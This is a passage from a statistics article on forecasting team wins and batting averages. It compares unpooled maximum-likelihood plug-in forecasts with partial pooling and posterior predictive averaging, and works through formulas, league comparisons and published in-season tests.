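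In the simplified league with only three strengths, the 9–2 team had a 60 percent posterior probability of being a .600 team, 36 percent of being a .500 team and 4 percent of being a .400 team. A .600 team would have a 51 percent chance of winning at least 91 of its remaining 151 games, as the 2026 Dodgers did. A .500 team would do so less than 1 percent of the time, and a .400 team practically never. Weighting these chances by the posterior probabilities gives a forecast of 31 percent. A plug-in forecast would instead treat the team as if its strength were known to be .557, its posterior average, and would give it a chance of less than 15 percent.

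With 30 teams of unknown strength, forecasters usually calculate the integral by simulation. Whelan and Wodon (2020), in *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model*, describe an online tool that simulated the end of the college hockey season 20,000 times, using the same maximum-likelihood strengths every time. They propose instead drawing new strengths from the posterior before each simulated season and using them for all of that season's games. The forecast probability of an outcome is still the share of simulations in which it occurs.

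### The remaining 151 games

For one team with a beta prior, no simulation is necessary. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, trace the Bayesian predictive distribution for counts of successes back to Laplace in 1774. If *p̂* is the pooled estimate after *n* games with *K* prior games, the number of wins in *m* future games has variance

$$m\hat p(1-\hat p)\times\frac{n+K+m}{n+K+1}.$$

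The first part is the plug-in variance, which includes only outcome noise. The fraction adds the uncertainty about the team's strength. For the 9–2 team, the three forecasts are:

| Forecast | Expected wins | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Log loss if 91 wins (Dodgers) | Log loss if 67 wins (Pirates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in at .818 | 123.5 | 4.7 | 114–133 | 21.8 | 55.7 |
| Plug-in at .538 | 81.3 | 6.1 | 69–93 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
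| Posterior predictive, *K* = 80 | 81.3 | 9.9 | 62–101 | 3.7 | 4.2 |

The unpooled plug-in forecast is centered far too high. Its interval is also the narrowest, because outcome noise is smaller for a team that wins nearly all its games. If the prior is right, fewer than one in a thousand teams that start 9–2 would finish inside that interval.

Shrinking the estimate corrects the center of the forecast interval but leaves the interval too narrow. That interval would contain the results of only about 79 percent of teams that start 9–2, and it misses the Pirates by two wins. The statistician Kuboki warns that plug-in forecasts can seriously understate how much future data will vary, because they assume that the strength is known. The posterior predictive interval includes both the Dodgers and the Pirates. The posterior predictive forecast gives a 9–2 team an 18 percent chance of winning at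 least 91 more games, compared with 7 percent under the plug-in forecast at .538.

Roberto Clemente's 1970 season shows the same problem. Stan's tutorial used partial pooling to forecast his season batting average from his first 45 at-bats, and its 80 percent interval ran from .255 to .359. Clemente finished at .352. An interval that uses the same model's average forecast and allows only for outcome noise runs from about .277 to .331, which excludes his final average.

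Averaging hardly changes the expected number of wins, so a score based only on expected wins barely reflects any benefit from it. Phelan and Whelan use such a score, so their results mainly measure the benefit of shrinkage. Testing the averaging as well requires scoring intervals or probabilities.

### Season totals and single games

An error in the team's estimated strength affects all 151 games in the same direction. If the team's true strength is .500, a forecaster who assumes .538 will overestimate its chances in every game. Luck varies from game to game and partly cancels out. The standard deviation due to luck therefore grows with the square root of the number of future games, while the standard deviation due to uncertain strength grows in proportion to that number. The two are equal when the number of future games is *n* + *K*, which is 91 for the 9–2 team. Over 151 games, the standard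 deviation is about 7.8 wins from uncertain strength and about 6.1 from luck.

| Games to forecast | Standard deviation of wins, plug-in at .538 | Standard deviation of wins, posterior predictive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 1.65 |
| 40 | 3.15 | 3.76 |
| 151 | 6.13 | 9.94 |

For a single game, the two forecasts are identical. The game can only be won or lost, and the chance of a win, averaged over the plausible strengths, is .538.

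In a Bradley–Terry model, averaging can slightly change the forecast for a single game because the win probability is a curved function of log-strength. For a strong favorite, overestimating the log-strength raises the probability less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Whelan and Wodon give the example of a best-of-three playoff series between Cornell and Quinnipiac in March 2018. Averaging reduced Cornell's chance of winning one game from a plug-in value of 81.7 percent to 80.0 percent. Its chance of winning the series fell further, from 91.1 to 88.2 percent.

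If Cornell had a fixed 80.0 percent chance in each game, it would win the series 89.6 percent of the time. The rest of the drop occurs because the games are not independent when the strengths are uncertain. A loss in the first game is evidence that Cornell's advantage is smaller than it seemed, which makes a second loss more likely.

These averaged figures rely on a normal approximation to the posterior. When Whelan and Wodon corrected for the approximation, the single-game probability returned to almost exactly the plug-in value, which they call a coincidence, but the series probability stayed just below 90 percent. The effect of averaging therefore seems more reliable for the series than for a single game.

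### Why log loss punishes extreme forecasts

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a plug-in forecast of .818 for the 9–2 team's next game scores badly. If teams with this start win 53.8 percent of their next games, the .818 forecast has an average log loss of 0.89, compared with 0.690 for a forecast of .538. Calling every game even averages 0.693, so the unpooled forecast is worse than ignoring the team's record. The penalty is much larger over a whole season. Plugging in .818 gives the Pirates' 67 wins a probability below 10⁻²⁴, compared with about 1.4 percent from the posterior predictive forecast.

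When an unbeaten team loses, the unpooled forecast has an infinite log loss, and one such game makes the average loss infinite. Even an average team has a small chance of starting 11–0, so before the season begins, the expected log loss of the unpooled plug-in forecast is infinite for every strength strictly between 0 and 1. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) concludes that maximum likelihood is generally inadequate for forecasts scored by log loss because it underestimates uncertainty.

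The simplest remedy is Laplace's estimate, which adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss. *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* (2026) reports a large improvement in log loss from using it on estimates from as few as 20 games, where some probabilities would otherwise have been exactly 0 or 1. But its prior is worth only two games, so it still gives the 9–2 team .769, which is far too high for baseball.

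Even a finite penalty for one upset can outweigh several good forecasts. Whelan and Wodon scored predictions for the national college hockey tournament by multiplying the probabilities given to the actual winners and dividing by the score for coin-toss forecasts, which is another form of log loss. In 2019, the maximum-likelihood forecasts scored slightly worse than coin tosses over the whole tournament because American International College beat St. Cloud State, a result with a very low forecast probability.

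Their results over the 17 tournaments from 2003 to 2019, however, did not establish whether these plug-in forecasts were better or worse than averaged forecasts with two prior games. The teams had already played 30 to 40 games each, and two prior games provide little shrinkage, so the comparison did not test early-season forecasting.

### Aitchison's result

Until 1975, the conventional approach was to plug in an estimate, according to *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (George, Liang and Xu, 2012). That year the statistician John Aitchison gave a general argument for averaging instead. He measured a forecast by its Kullback–Leibler loss, the expected extra log loss compared with a forecaster who knows the true strength.

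Aitchison proved that if strengths come from a known prior, no forecast has a lower average log loss than the posterior predictive forecast based on that prior. This is because, given the record, future results occur with the posterior predictive probabilities, and expected log loss is lowest when the forecast probabilities match the true ones. The guarantee requires the right prior and applies to the average over all strengths, so another forecast may do better for a particular team.

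His second result doesn't require strengths to come from a prior. It assumes that the estimate and the future result are both normal, with the same unknown mean and known variances. Let *r* be the variance of the estimate divided by the variance of the future result. A forecast that averages over a flat prior has the same center as the maximum-likelihood plug-in forecast but adds the two variances together. The expected losses are

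$$\text{plug-in: } \frac{r}{2},\qquad\qquad \text{averaged: } \frac{1}{2}\log(1+r).$$

Since log(1 + *r*) is less than *r* for positive *r*, averaging has the lower expected loss whatever the true mean is. The flat prior doesn't shrink the estimate, so the whole improvement comes from the wider forecast.

Using the same formulas with a normal approximation to win totals, one can compare the effects of shrinking and averaging. Without pooling, *r* is about *m*/*n*. With a correct prior worth *K* games, it is about *m*/(*n* + *K*), and the losses are averages over the league. For 151 games forecast from 11, the expected losses are:

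| | Plug-in | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Unpooled | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Pooled, *K* = 80 | 0.83 | 0.49 |

Shrinking the estimate and averaging over its uncertainty each remove most of the unpooled plug-in forecast's expected loss, and doing both removes even more. Averaging helps much less after shrinking, because less uncertainty remains.

Stan's tutorial measured the benefit of averaging on the 18 batters from 1970. It first scored forecasts that each used a single set of abilities drawn at random from the posterior, then scored forecasts that averaged the probabilities over all the draws. Higher scores are better:

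| | Single draw (average score) | Averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | −207.8 | −81.5 |
| Partial pooling | −99.6 | −71.8 |
| Complete pooling | −81.8 | −73.1 |

A random draw is a worse guess than the posterior mean, so this comparison exaggerates how much averaging improves on an ordinary plug-in forecast. The tutorial's no-pooling model also has a weak prior on each player, which makes its estimates less extreme than maximum likelihood estimates. Partial pooling had the best score once the forecasts were averaged, but its lead over complete pooling was too small to mean much with 18 players.

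Shrinkage has a guarantee for predictions similar to Stein's theorem for estimates. In 2001 Fumiyasu Komaki proved that, with three or more unknown means, forecasts from a prior that shrinks the estimates have a lower expected loss than forecasts from the flat prior, whatever the true means are. George, Liang and Xu (2006), in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss*, extended this to a wide class of priors. Brown, George and Xu (2008), in *Admissible predictive density estimation*, showed that in this normal problem every forecast that no other forecast dominates is a posterior predictive forecast under some prior, possibly one whose total weight is infinite.

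These results depend on how one measures error. Kullback–Leibler loss averages over the outcomes that the true strength would produce. If one averages instead over the outcomes that the forecast predicts, the best Bayesian forecast is itself a plug-in forecast, as *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (2017) explains. Log loss on actual games corresponds to the first measure, which Aitchison studied.

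### Repairing maximum-likelihood intervals

A forecaster who prefers maximum likelihood can still allow for the uncertainty in the estimate. Tian and colleagues review several ways to do this without a league-wide prior. One is to calibrate the interval with a bootstrap, a method that uses simulated data to measure error. For the 9–2 team, the steps are:

1. Simulate an 11-game start for a team of strength .818, and estimate its strength from that start alone.
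2. Simulate 151 more games at the original strength of .818, and find where the result falls in the plug-in forecast based on the new estimate.
3. Repeat many times. If results fall outside the nominal 95 percent intervals too often, widen the original interval accordingly.

For many continuous measurements, this reduces the error in an interval's coverage from order 1/*n* to order 1/*n*². It doesn't work directly for an unbeaten team, because every simulated start would be unbeaten too. Even at a strength of .818, about 11 percent of simulated starts are 11–0 and give an estimated strength of 1.

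The plug-in interval needs a large correction when the forecast covers many more games than have been played. For an average team, the nominal 95 percent interval for the remaining 151 games, based on the first 11 games, contains the actual total less than 40 percent of the time. Halfway through the season, with 81 games played and 81 left, the interval still contains it only about 83 percent of the time. More data doesn't help if the number of games to forecast grows at the same rate. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) proves a related failure for forecasts of how many more events will occur in a group already under observation, and it also uses calibration to correct the intervals.

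There are also direct formulas. One by Krishnamoorthy and Peng, which Tian and colleagues review, allows for luck in both past and future games. For the 9–2 team, it gives a 95 percent interval of 78 to 144 further wins, which includes the Dodgers' 91 but not the Pirates' 67.

The interval's 95 percent coverage is approximate and is an average over all the starts a team of fixed strength might have, so it doesn't apply specifically to teams that start 9–2. If the prior with *K* = 80 is right, about 35 percent of those teams would finish below the interval.

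The adjusted interval is wider, but it is still based on an estimate of .818. A team that started 2–9 would get an interval of 7 to 73 wins in its remaining games, which doesn't overlap with the 9–2 team's. With partial pooling, the intervals are 50 to 89 wins for the 2–9 team and 62 to 101 for the 9–2 team, so the 2–9 team could plausibly win more of its remaining games than the 9–2 team.

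## Why the advantage fades as games accumulate

After 11 games, the unpooled and pooled forecasts for the 9–2 team are 42 wins apart. If the team kept winning at the same rate until it had 15 games left, the forecasts would be less than two wins apart. The two methods also become almost equally accurate at forecasting the remaining wins. A few short formulas show how quickly this happens.

### The error in a team's estimated strength

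Let *v* = *p*(1 − *p*) be the variance of a single game, about .25 for most baseball teams. Suppose also that the prior is correct, so true strengths vary around the league average with variance τ² = *v*/*K*. Averaged over the league, the expected squared errors in a team's estimated chance of winning are

$$\text{unpooled: } \frac{v}{n},\qquad \text{partial pooling: } \frac{v}{n+K},\qquad \text{complete pooling: } \frac{v}{K}.$$

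The unpooled error is the variance of a winning percentage, and the complete-pooling error is the variance of the true strengths. The partial-pooling error is the posterior variance, σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²). Substituting *v*/*n* for σ² and *v*/*K* for τ² gives *v*/(*n* + *K*).

A pooled estimate after *n* games is as accurate, on average, as a winning percentage from *n* + *K* games. With *K* = 80, a forecaster who pools after 11 games does as well as one who waits until July to use each team's 91-game record.

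The gap between the unpooled and pooled errors is

$$\frac{v}{n}-\frac{v}{n+K}=\frac{vK}{n(n+K)}.$$

When *n* is much smaller than *K*, the gap is close to *v*/*n*, so pooling removes nearly all of the unpooled error. When *n* is much larger than *K*, the gap is close to *vK*/*n*². Doubling the number of games therefore cuts the gap roughly in half early on and to about a quarter later.

Since *n* + *K* is larger than both *n* and *K*, partial pooling has the lowest expected error throughout the season. Unpooled estimates have a higher expected error than the league average until *n* = *K*, about halfway through a baseball season. Palmer found the same point by comparing ability with luck. If true winning percentages have a standard deviation of .055, then after 81 games ability and luck each contribute a standard deviation of about 4.5 wins.

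The value of *K* doesn't have to be exact for partial pooling to beat the unpooled estimates. If the forecaster uses *K*′ prior games when the correct number is *K*, the expected squared error becomes

$$\frac{v\,(n+K'^2/K)}{(n+K')^2}.$$

The expected squared error of pooling with *K*′ prior games instead of *K* is below the unpooled error, *v*/*n*, for every *n* as long as *K*′ is no more than twice *K*. Until *n* reaches *K*, any amount of pooling is better than none. After 81 games, using 40 or 160 prior games instead of 80 raises the typical error from .039 to .042, while the unpooled estimates have a typical error of .056.

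### From strengths to wins

To forecast wins in the remaining *m* games, the forecaster multiplies the estimated strength by *m*, which multiplies its squared error by *m*². Outcome noise adds *mv*, whichever method the forecaster uses:

$$\text{expected squared error in wins}=m^2\times(\text{squared error in strength})+mv.$$

If the errors are roughly normal, the mean absolute error is about 0.80 times the square root of this. For a 162-game season with *K* = 80, the expected mean absolute errors, in wins, are:

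| Games played | Games left | Unpooled | Partial pooling | League average | True strengths known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 151 | 18.8 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 25 | 137 | 11.9 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| 52 | 110 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| 81 | 81 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 147 | 15 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Partially pooled forecasts are more accurate than unpooled ones by 10.8 wins after 11 games, 0.7 after 81 and 0.03 after 147. Phelan and Whelan saw a similar pattern in real seasons, where the two methods' errors began to converge in July.

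The advantage fades partly because each team's record becomes less noisy. The standard error of a winning percentage falls from .151 after 11 games to .056 after 81, which leaves less error for pooling to remove. The weight on the prior also falls, from 88 percent to 50 percent, so the two estimates move closer together. As a result, the gap between the squared errors in strength shrinks to a thirteenth of its earlier size. With fewer games left to forecast, the same error in strength also produces a smaller error in forecast wins, which shrinks the gap between the squared errors in wins by a further factor of 3.5.

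If the prior is correct, the unpooled forecast's expected squared error exceeds the partially pooled forecast's by exactly the average squared difference between the two forecasts. Once the forecasts nearly agree, neither can be much more accurate than the other. They typically differ by 21 wins after 11 games, 3.2 after 81 and 0.4 after 147.

Outcome noise makes the remaining difference between the two forecasts look smaller. It accounts for 7 percent of the unpooled forecast's expected squared error after 11 games, half after 81, and 91 percent after 147. Without outcome noise, the mean absolute errors after 81 games would be 3.6 wins for the unpooled forecast and 2.5 for the pooled one. Adding the same noise to both reduces the gap from 1.0 wins to 0.7.

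By September, unpooled maximum likelihood can easily forecast better than partial pooling in a single season by chance. With 15 games left, partial pooling's average error across 30 teams is expected to be 0.03 wins lower, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.07 wins.

The pooled estimates of strength are still clearly better after 147 games, when the unpooled estimates have 54 percent more expected squared error. This hardly affects a forecast of only 15 more games, but it would matter more to someone who wanted to know how good the teams really were.

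### Where the gain comes from in April

After 11 games, predicting .500 for every team achieves about 97 percent of partial pooling's improvement over the unpooled forecasts. Using the teams' records adds the other 3 percent.

Teams' records become more useful for forecasting as the season goes on. After 25 games, ignoring the records and predicting the league average for every team still achieves 87 percent of partial pooling's improvement over unpooled maximum likelihood. That share falls to 54 percent after 52 games and to zero after 81. Partial pooling's advantage over the league average is largest about a third of the way through the season, at nearly 0.8 wins.

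Beating maximum likelihood by a wide margin in April doesn't show that a model is good at telling strong teams from weak ones. A test should also compare the model with the league average, which is much harder to beat that early in the season.

### The same comparison in log loss

If a team's true chance of winning is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected extra log loss from using *q* is approximately (*q* − *p*)²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)) per game. Substituting the expected squared errors gives

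$$\text{unpooled: } \frac{1}{2n},\qquad \text{partial pooling: } \frac{1}{2(n+K)},\qquad \text{complete pooling: } \frac{1}{2K}.$$

The variance *v* cancels, so these losses depend only on numbers of games. They apply to games against average opponents. If the forecaster must estimate both teams' strengths, the losses roughly double.

After 11 games, the extra loss per game, compared with forecasts that use every team's true strength, is about 0.045 without pooling and 0.0055 with partial pooling. After 81 games, the figures are 0.0062 and 0.0031. Predicting .500 for every game gives an extra loss of 0.0063 throughout the season. In mid-April, errors in the unpooled estimates add about seven times that much.

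The approximation assumes that *q* is fairly close to *p*, so it is least reliable for the unpooled forecast early in the season, when unbeaten starts make the true expected log loss infinite. The approximation is good for partial pooling from the start of the season because the estimates never move far from .500.

### What happens with unlimited data

Under the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior distribution approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate. This normal distribution is centered on the maximum-likelihood estimate and has the variance that standard large-sample theory gives for that estimate, so the prior no longer matters in the limit. For a team that has won *w* of *n* games, the posterior becomes approximately normal as *n* grows, with mean *w*/*n* and variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the team's true probability of winning a game.

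The main conditions, stated informally, are:

- **The model is correct and well behaved.** The likelihood changes smoothly with the strengths, and different strengths imply different probabilities for the results. In a Bradley–Terry model, the schedule must connect the teams.
- **The true strength is not at the edge of its range.** A team that could never lose would violate this.
- **The prior allows for the truth.** Its density must be continuous and above zero near the true strength. Complete pooling fails this condition because it rules out every strength except the league average, so no amount of data can correct it.
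- **Each team's data keep growing while the number of strengths stays fixed.** Adding more teams with 11 games each improves the estimate of the league's spread but doesn't make any team's own record more reliable.

The strengths must also stay fixed while the results accumulate. FanGraphs' *Regression with Changing Talent Levels* points out that the usual formula for prior games relies on this simplification.

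The theorem holds because the prior's influence shrinks faster than the uncertainty does. The pooled and unpooled estimates differ by *K*/(*n* + *K*) times the record's distance from .500, and this difference eventually falls in proportion to 1/*n*, while the standard error falls only in proportion to 1/√*n*.

A baseball season is too short for this limit to describe it well. For a team that wins 60 percent of its games, the two estimates still differ by .033 after 162 games, almost as much as the standard error of .038. After 1,620 games at the same strength, the difference would be .005 and the standard error .012. The theorem shows that the choice of method eventually stops mattering, but a forecaster has to compare *n* with *K* to know whether it already has.

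### How *K* differs between sports

Football's *K* is much smaller than baseball's, and basketball's is smaller still. Lopez and colleagues estimated team strengths in four North American leagues from betting odds, mostly for the seasons from 2006 to 2016. On the log-odds scale, *K* is about 4/τ², and their estimates imply:

| League | Spread of log-strengths | *K* | Estimate after a 9–2 start | Games in a season | Weight on a team's record after a full season |
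|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball (MLB) | 0.182 | 121 | .527 | 162 | 57% |
| Hockey (NHL) | 0.246 | 66 | .545 | 82 | 55% |
| Football (NFL) | 0.559 | 13 | .647 | 16 | 56% |
| Basketball (NBA) | 0.660 | 9 | .673 | 82 | 90% |

In baseball, hockey and football, the length of the season almost exactly offsets the difference in *K*. A full season's record should get a weight of 55 to 57 percent in all three, although a baseball team plays ten times as many games as a football team. Basketball teams, however, reach *n* = *K* after about a ninth of the season, so pooling helps for a much shorter time.

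The *K* of 121 for baseball is well above the 80 that Glickman found by cross-validation. One likely reason is that bookmakers don't know the true strengths either. Sensible estimates of uncertain strengths vary less than the strengths do, so a spread calculated from betting odds will tend to be too small and the resulting *K* too large. Palmer's figures, which come from wins and losses, imply a *K* of about 83 for baseball, 13 for football and 11 for basketball. The football and basketball values agree closely with those from betting odds.

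Wolfson and Koopmeiners (2015), in *Who's good this year?*, compared the same four sports by counting correctly predicted winners. They fitted unpooled models to random samples of each season's games, ranging from one eighth to seven eighths of the season, and predicted the rest. In basketball, accuracy stopped improving after about 25 to 30 games per team, or roughly three times *K*. In football it kept improving through most seasons, as expected, since even the largest samples contained only about *K* games per team. In two hockey seasons, picking the home team beat models fitted to half the games, which is 41 per team and below hockey's *K* of 66.

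Wolfson and Koopmeiners conclude that a football game is about four times as informative as a basketball game, and their figures imply that it is about 26 times as informative as a baseball game. The values of *K* suggest smaller differences, with football and basketball games about equally informative and a football game about nine times as informative as a baseball game.

The disagreement comes from their measure, the average gain in correct predictions per game played. In basketball, most of the gain comes in the first 25 games, so averaging over 72 games makes each one look less informative. In baseball, even perfect knowledge of the teams would add few correct predictions. Lopez and colleagues estimate that the better team's chance of winning a typical game at a neutral site is only 56 percent in baseball, compared with 67 percent in basketball. Wolfson and Koopmeiners never predicted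 more than 58 percent of baseball games correctly, even with 140 games per team.

Individual players need their own value of *K*. Palmer's figures for regular hitters from 2001 to 2010 imply a *K* of about 600 at-bats, but those players averaged only about 470 in a season. By this estimate, a regular hitter's own batting average doesn't forecast better than the group average within one season. Brown found a similar result for the 2005 season, when non-pitchers' own averages over five months predicted the last month slightly less well than the group's average did.

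### How *K* changes within a sport

Palmer also lists the variation in baseball teams' wins by decade. Subtracting the variation due to luck gives a *K* of about 23 for 1901–1910, 41 for the 1950s, 101 for the 1980s and 82 for 2011–2016. A 9–2 start would have justified an estimate of about .603 in 1901–1910 but only .531 in the 1980s, because the teams had become much more evenly matched.

Other leagues have changed too. In *When Do Sports Leagues Stop Being Competitive?*, Li, Xu and Hu (2026) analyzed 9,500 English Premier League soccer matches from 25 seasons. Their model groups seasons by how much the teams differed in ability, without assuming that the same clubs were strong each year. They found that the differences grew in 2005/06 and stayed larger except in 2010/11. A forecaster who estimated *K* from Premier League seasons before 2005 would therefore have pooled too much in most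 of the seasons that followed. Using the same model for the NBA, they found repeated switches between more and less balanced periods.

*K* depends on the spread across the whole league, so a close title race is not a reason to raise it. Li and colleagues point out that Manchester City and Manchester United finished level on 89 points in 2011/12, but the third-placed team was 19 points behind.

The value of *K* also depends on what the forecaster knows about each team before the season. *How much of an NBA team's won-loss record is from skill* (2025), a post on Gelman's blog, examines the NBA in December 2023, when teams had played about 30 games. Their winning percentages had a standard deviation of .18, compared with .09 from luck alone, which implies a *K* of about 10 for a prior centered on .500. The post then compares preseason betting lines with December's. In forecasting the remaining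 games, bettors gave the preseason line about 65 percent of the weight and the team's record 35 percent, which implies a *K* of about 56 for a prior based on the preseason line.

A preseason line can be worth more games than the league average because it already accounts for much of the difference between teams. If it is worth 56 games, true strengths vary around the preseason lines with a standard deviation of about .067, compared with .155 around the league average. But the 56-game figure comes from how bettors changed their forecasts, so it measures how much they trusted the preseason lines but not whether that trust was justified.

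The Detroit Pistons won 2 of their first 30 games that season and 12 of the remaining 52. Projecting their own record over those 52 games gives 3.5 wins, and projecting the league average gives 26. Partial pooling toward .500 with *K* = 10 gives 9, and a prior worth 56 games at their preseason line of .340 gives about 13.

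## What in-season tests on teams and players found

The calculated errors assume that strengths stay fixed and that the prior is correct, but either assumption can fail in a real season. The two most direct tests of the methods on real results come from baseball, one on teams and one on batters.

### Thirty baseball teams

For each of 11 dates in the 2017 season, Phelan and Whelan fitted their hierarchical Bradley–Terry model to every game up to that date and forecast each team's wins in its remaining games. They also made forecasts from the unpooled maximum-likelihood fit to the same games. The table shows the forecasts' mean absolute errors, in wins, beside the errors that the formulas predict for a prior worth 80 games. The numbers of games played are approximate.

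| Date | Games played | Pooled, actual | Unpooled, actual | Pooled, calculated | Unpooled, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 15 | 11 | 8.82 | 24.65 | 8.0 | 18.8 |
| May 1 | 25 | 7.31 | 12.49 | 7.1 | 11.9 |
| May 15 | 37 | 6.20 | 9.84 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| June 1 | 52 | 4.72 | 6.90 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| June 15 | 66 | 4.32 | 4.81 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| July 1 | 81 | 4.04 | 4.17 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| July 15 | 90 | 3.90 | 4.01 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
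| August 1 | 105 | 3.58 | 3.89 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| August 15 | 118 | 3.32 | 3.26 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| September 1 | 134 | 2.57 | 2.59 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| September 15 | 147 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

In mid-April the unpooled forecasts missed by nearly 16 wins more than the pooled ones. The gap shrank to about 2 wins by June 1 and 0.1 by July 1. On August 15 the unpooled forecasts were very slightly better.

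Most of the actual errors are close to the calculated ones. The main exception is the unpooled error on April 15, which was almost 6 wins higher than calculated. Luck would typically move an average over 30 teams by only 2 or 3 wins. The gap is probably because the formula treats every opponent as average, while the Bradley–Terry fit also has to estimate each opponent's strength. After 11 games, a team has usually met only three or four opponents.

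Phelan and Whelan call the pooled forecasts "significantly better" in the first half of the season but give no significance test. They do report how much the errors varied across teams, which allows a rough test. On April 15 the errors had a standard deviation of 6.58 wins with pooling and 17.34 without. If the two sets of errors were independent, the gap between their averages would have a standard error of about 3.4 wins, and the actual gap is nearly five times that. The gap is 2.3 standard errors on May 1, 1.8 on June 1 and 0.4 on June 15. The true standard errors are probably smaller, because both forecasts for a team are scored against the same results and their errors tend to rise and fall together.

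The 2017 results are therefore good evidence for pooling in April and May but weak evidence about the later months. The 11 dates are also not separate tests, because the games after July 1 count toward the error at every earlier date too.

Phelan and Whelan also averaged the errors over the seven seasons from 2011 to 2017. They graph these averages without giving the numbers, and describe the same pattern. Pooling was much more accurate when teams had played few games, remained more accurate into July, and then performed about as well as maximum likelihood. Its errors also varied less from team to team. The averages cover 210 team-seasons, so the early advantage was not peculiar to 2017.

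### What the team test left out

The test did not include a league-average forecast, but the final standings allow a rough estimate of its error. Predicting 81 wins for every team before the 2017 season would have been off by an average of 9.5 wins. The equivalent forecast for the 151 games left on April 15 would have been off by about 8.9. Phelan and Whelan's model was off by 8.82, so two weeks into the season it was barely more accurate than predicting an average record for every team.

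As of June 1, the pooled forecasts missed by 4.72 wins over the remaining games. The league-average forecast would have missed by about 6.9, the same as unpooled maximum likelihood, so the results to that point had clearly made the pooled forecasts more accurate.

The test also didn't include a penalized maximum-likelihood forecast. A ridge penalty of a sensible size, or the baseball analysts' rule of adding about 70 average games, gives nearly the same strength estimates as the hierarchical model. Either would probably have removed most of the unpooled error in April. The results support shrinking the estimates, but they don't show that this requires a hierarchical model.

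Phelan and Whelan accept that other approaches could forecast more accurately, but they wanted to rank teams only on their results. Their model therefore ignores players, injuries and trades and gives each team one strength for the whole season. As a result, both methods would miss a team's improvement in July.

The errors in the table also fall partly because fewer games remain. The pooled error per remaining game was .058 wins on April 15, .043 on June 1, .050 on July 1 and .117 on September 15. It was highest in September because luck evens out less over 15 games than over 151, not because the model had become worse at judging teams. The noise in game outcomes must be removed from a method's errors to see how well it estimates team strength.

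### Batters in the 2005 season

In the main version of his test on individual players, Brown used each major league batter's hits and at-bats from April to June 2005 to forecast the player's batting average from July to early October. He fitted the methods to the 567 batters with at least 11 at-bats in the first period and scored them on the 499 who also had at least 11 in the second. He used no results from earlier seasons and gave every player equal weight.

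For a player with *H* hits in *N* at-bats, he worked with the transformed average

$$X=\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{H+1/4}{N+1/2}}.$$

Luck gives *X* a variance of about 1/(4*N*). Adding 1/4 to the hits and 1/2 to the at-bats removes nearly all of the transformation's bias for players with few at-bats.

Suppose a method forecasts δ*ᵢ* for player *i*, who then has a transformed average of *X*₂*ᵢ* over *N*₂*ᵢ* later at-bats. Brown estimated the method's total error as

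$$\sum_i (X_{2i}-\delta_i)^2-\sum_i\frac{1}{4N_{2i}}.$$

The second sum is the outcome noise, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of the error in the abilities themselves.

For non-pitchers, Brown's figures imply that a forecast using the group's average would have about 67 percent of the expected squared error of one using each player's own average. Subtracting the outcome noise lowers the figure to 33 percent.

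Brown then divided each method's error by the error from using the players' own averages. A value below 1 means that the method did better than those averages:

| Forecast | 1 month, all batters | 3 months, all batters | 3 months, nonpitchers | 3 months, pitchers | 5 months, nonpitchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group average | 0.250 | 0.852 | 0.378 | 0.127 | 0.955 |
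| Partial pooling, spread from method of moments | 0.240 | 0.593 | 0.387 | 0.129 | 0.904 |
| Partial pooling, spread from maximum likelihood | – | 0.902 | 0.398 | 0.117 | – |
| Partial pooling, flat prior on τ² | – | 0.884 | 0.391 | 0.128 | – |
| James–Stein | 0.218 | 0.525 | 0.359 | 0.164 | 0.808 |
| Nonparametric | 0.169 | 0.508 | 0.372 | 0.212 | 0.944 |

The players' own averages gave the worst forecasts in every column. After one month, the other methods' error was 0.17 to 0.25 times that of the players' own averages. For nonpitchers, the ratio was 0.36 to 0.40 after three months and 0.81 to 0.96 after five.

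The columns cover different groups of players, so they don't show a single trend. The one-month test includes both pitchers and nonpitchers with at least 11 at-bats, though few pitchers had that many by the end of April. The five-month test leaves out pitchers and anyone with 25 or fewer at-bats. If the nonpitchers in the three-month test had kept accumulating at-bats at the same rate, the group average's relative error would have risen from 0.38 to about 0.63 after five months, not to 0.955. Leaving out the players with the fewest at-bats probably explains some of the difference, because their own averages were the least reliable. Chance may also explain some of it, because only about a month of results was left for scoring.

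The results also don't establish which form of shrinkage is best. Brown simulated seasons with abilities and at-bats like the real ones. Leaving out the players' own averages, the differences between the methods had standard deviations of about 0.05 to 0.20, so another season could easily put the methods in a different order. The simulations firmly confirmed only that the players' own averages were worse than all the alternatives.

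For nonpitchers after three months, the group average predicted as well as most forms of partial pooling. Partial pooling did better when Brown weighted each player's error by his first-half at-bats. The ordinary group average then had a relative error of 0.61, or 0.56 if the average was weighted in the same way, while partial pooling and James–Stein had between 0.47 and 0.49. Regular players' records contain enough information to improve on the group average, but the gain looks much smaller when every player counts equally because many players have short records.

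### Pitchers and hitters together

Two versions of partial pooling did badly when Brown put all 567 batters in one group. The version that estimated the spread by maximum likelihood had a relative error of 0.902, worse than the group average's 0.852. The version with a flat prior did about as badly.

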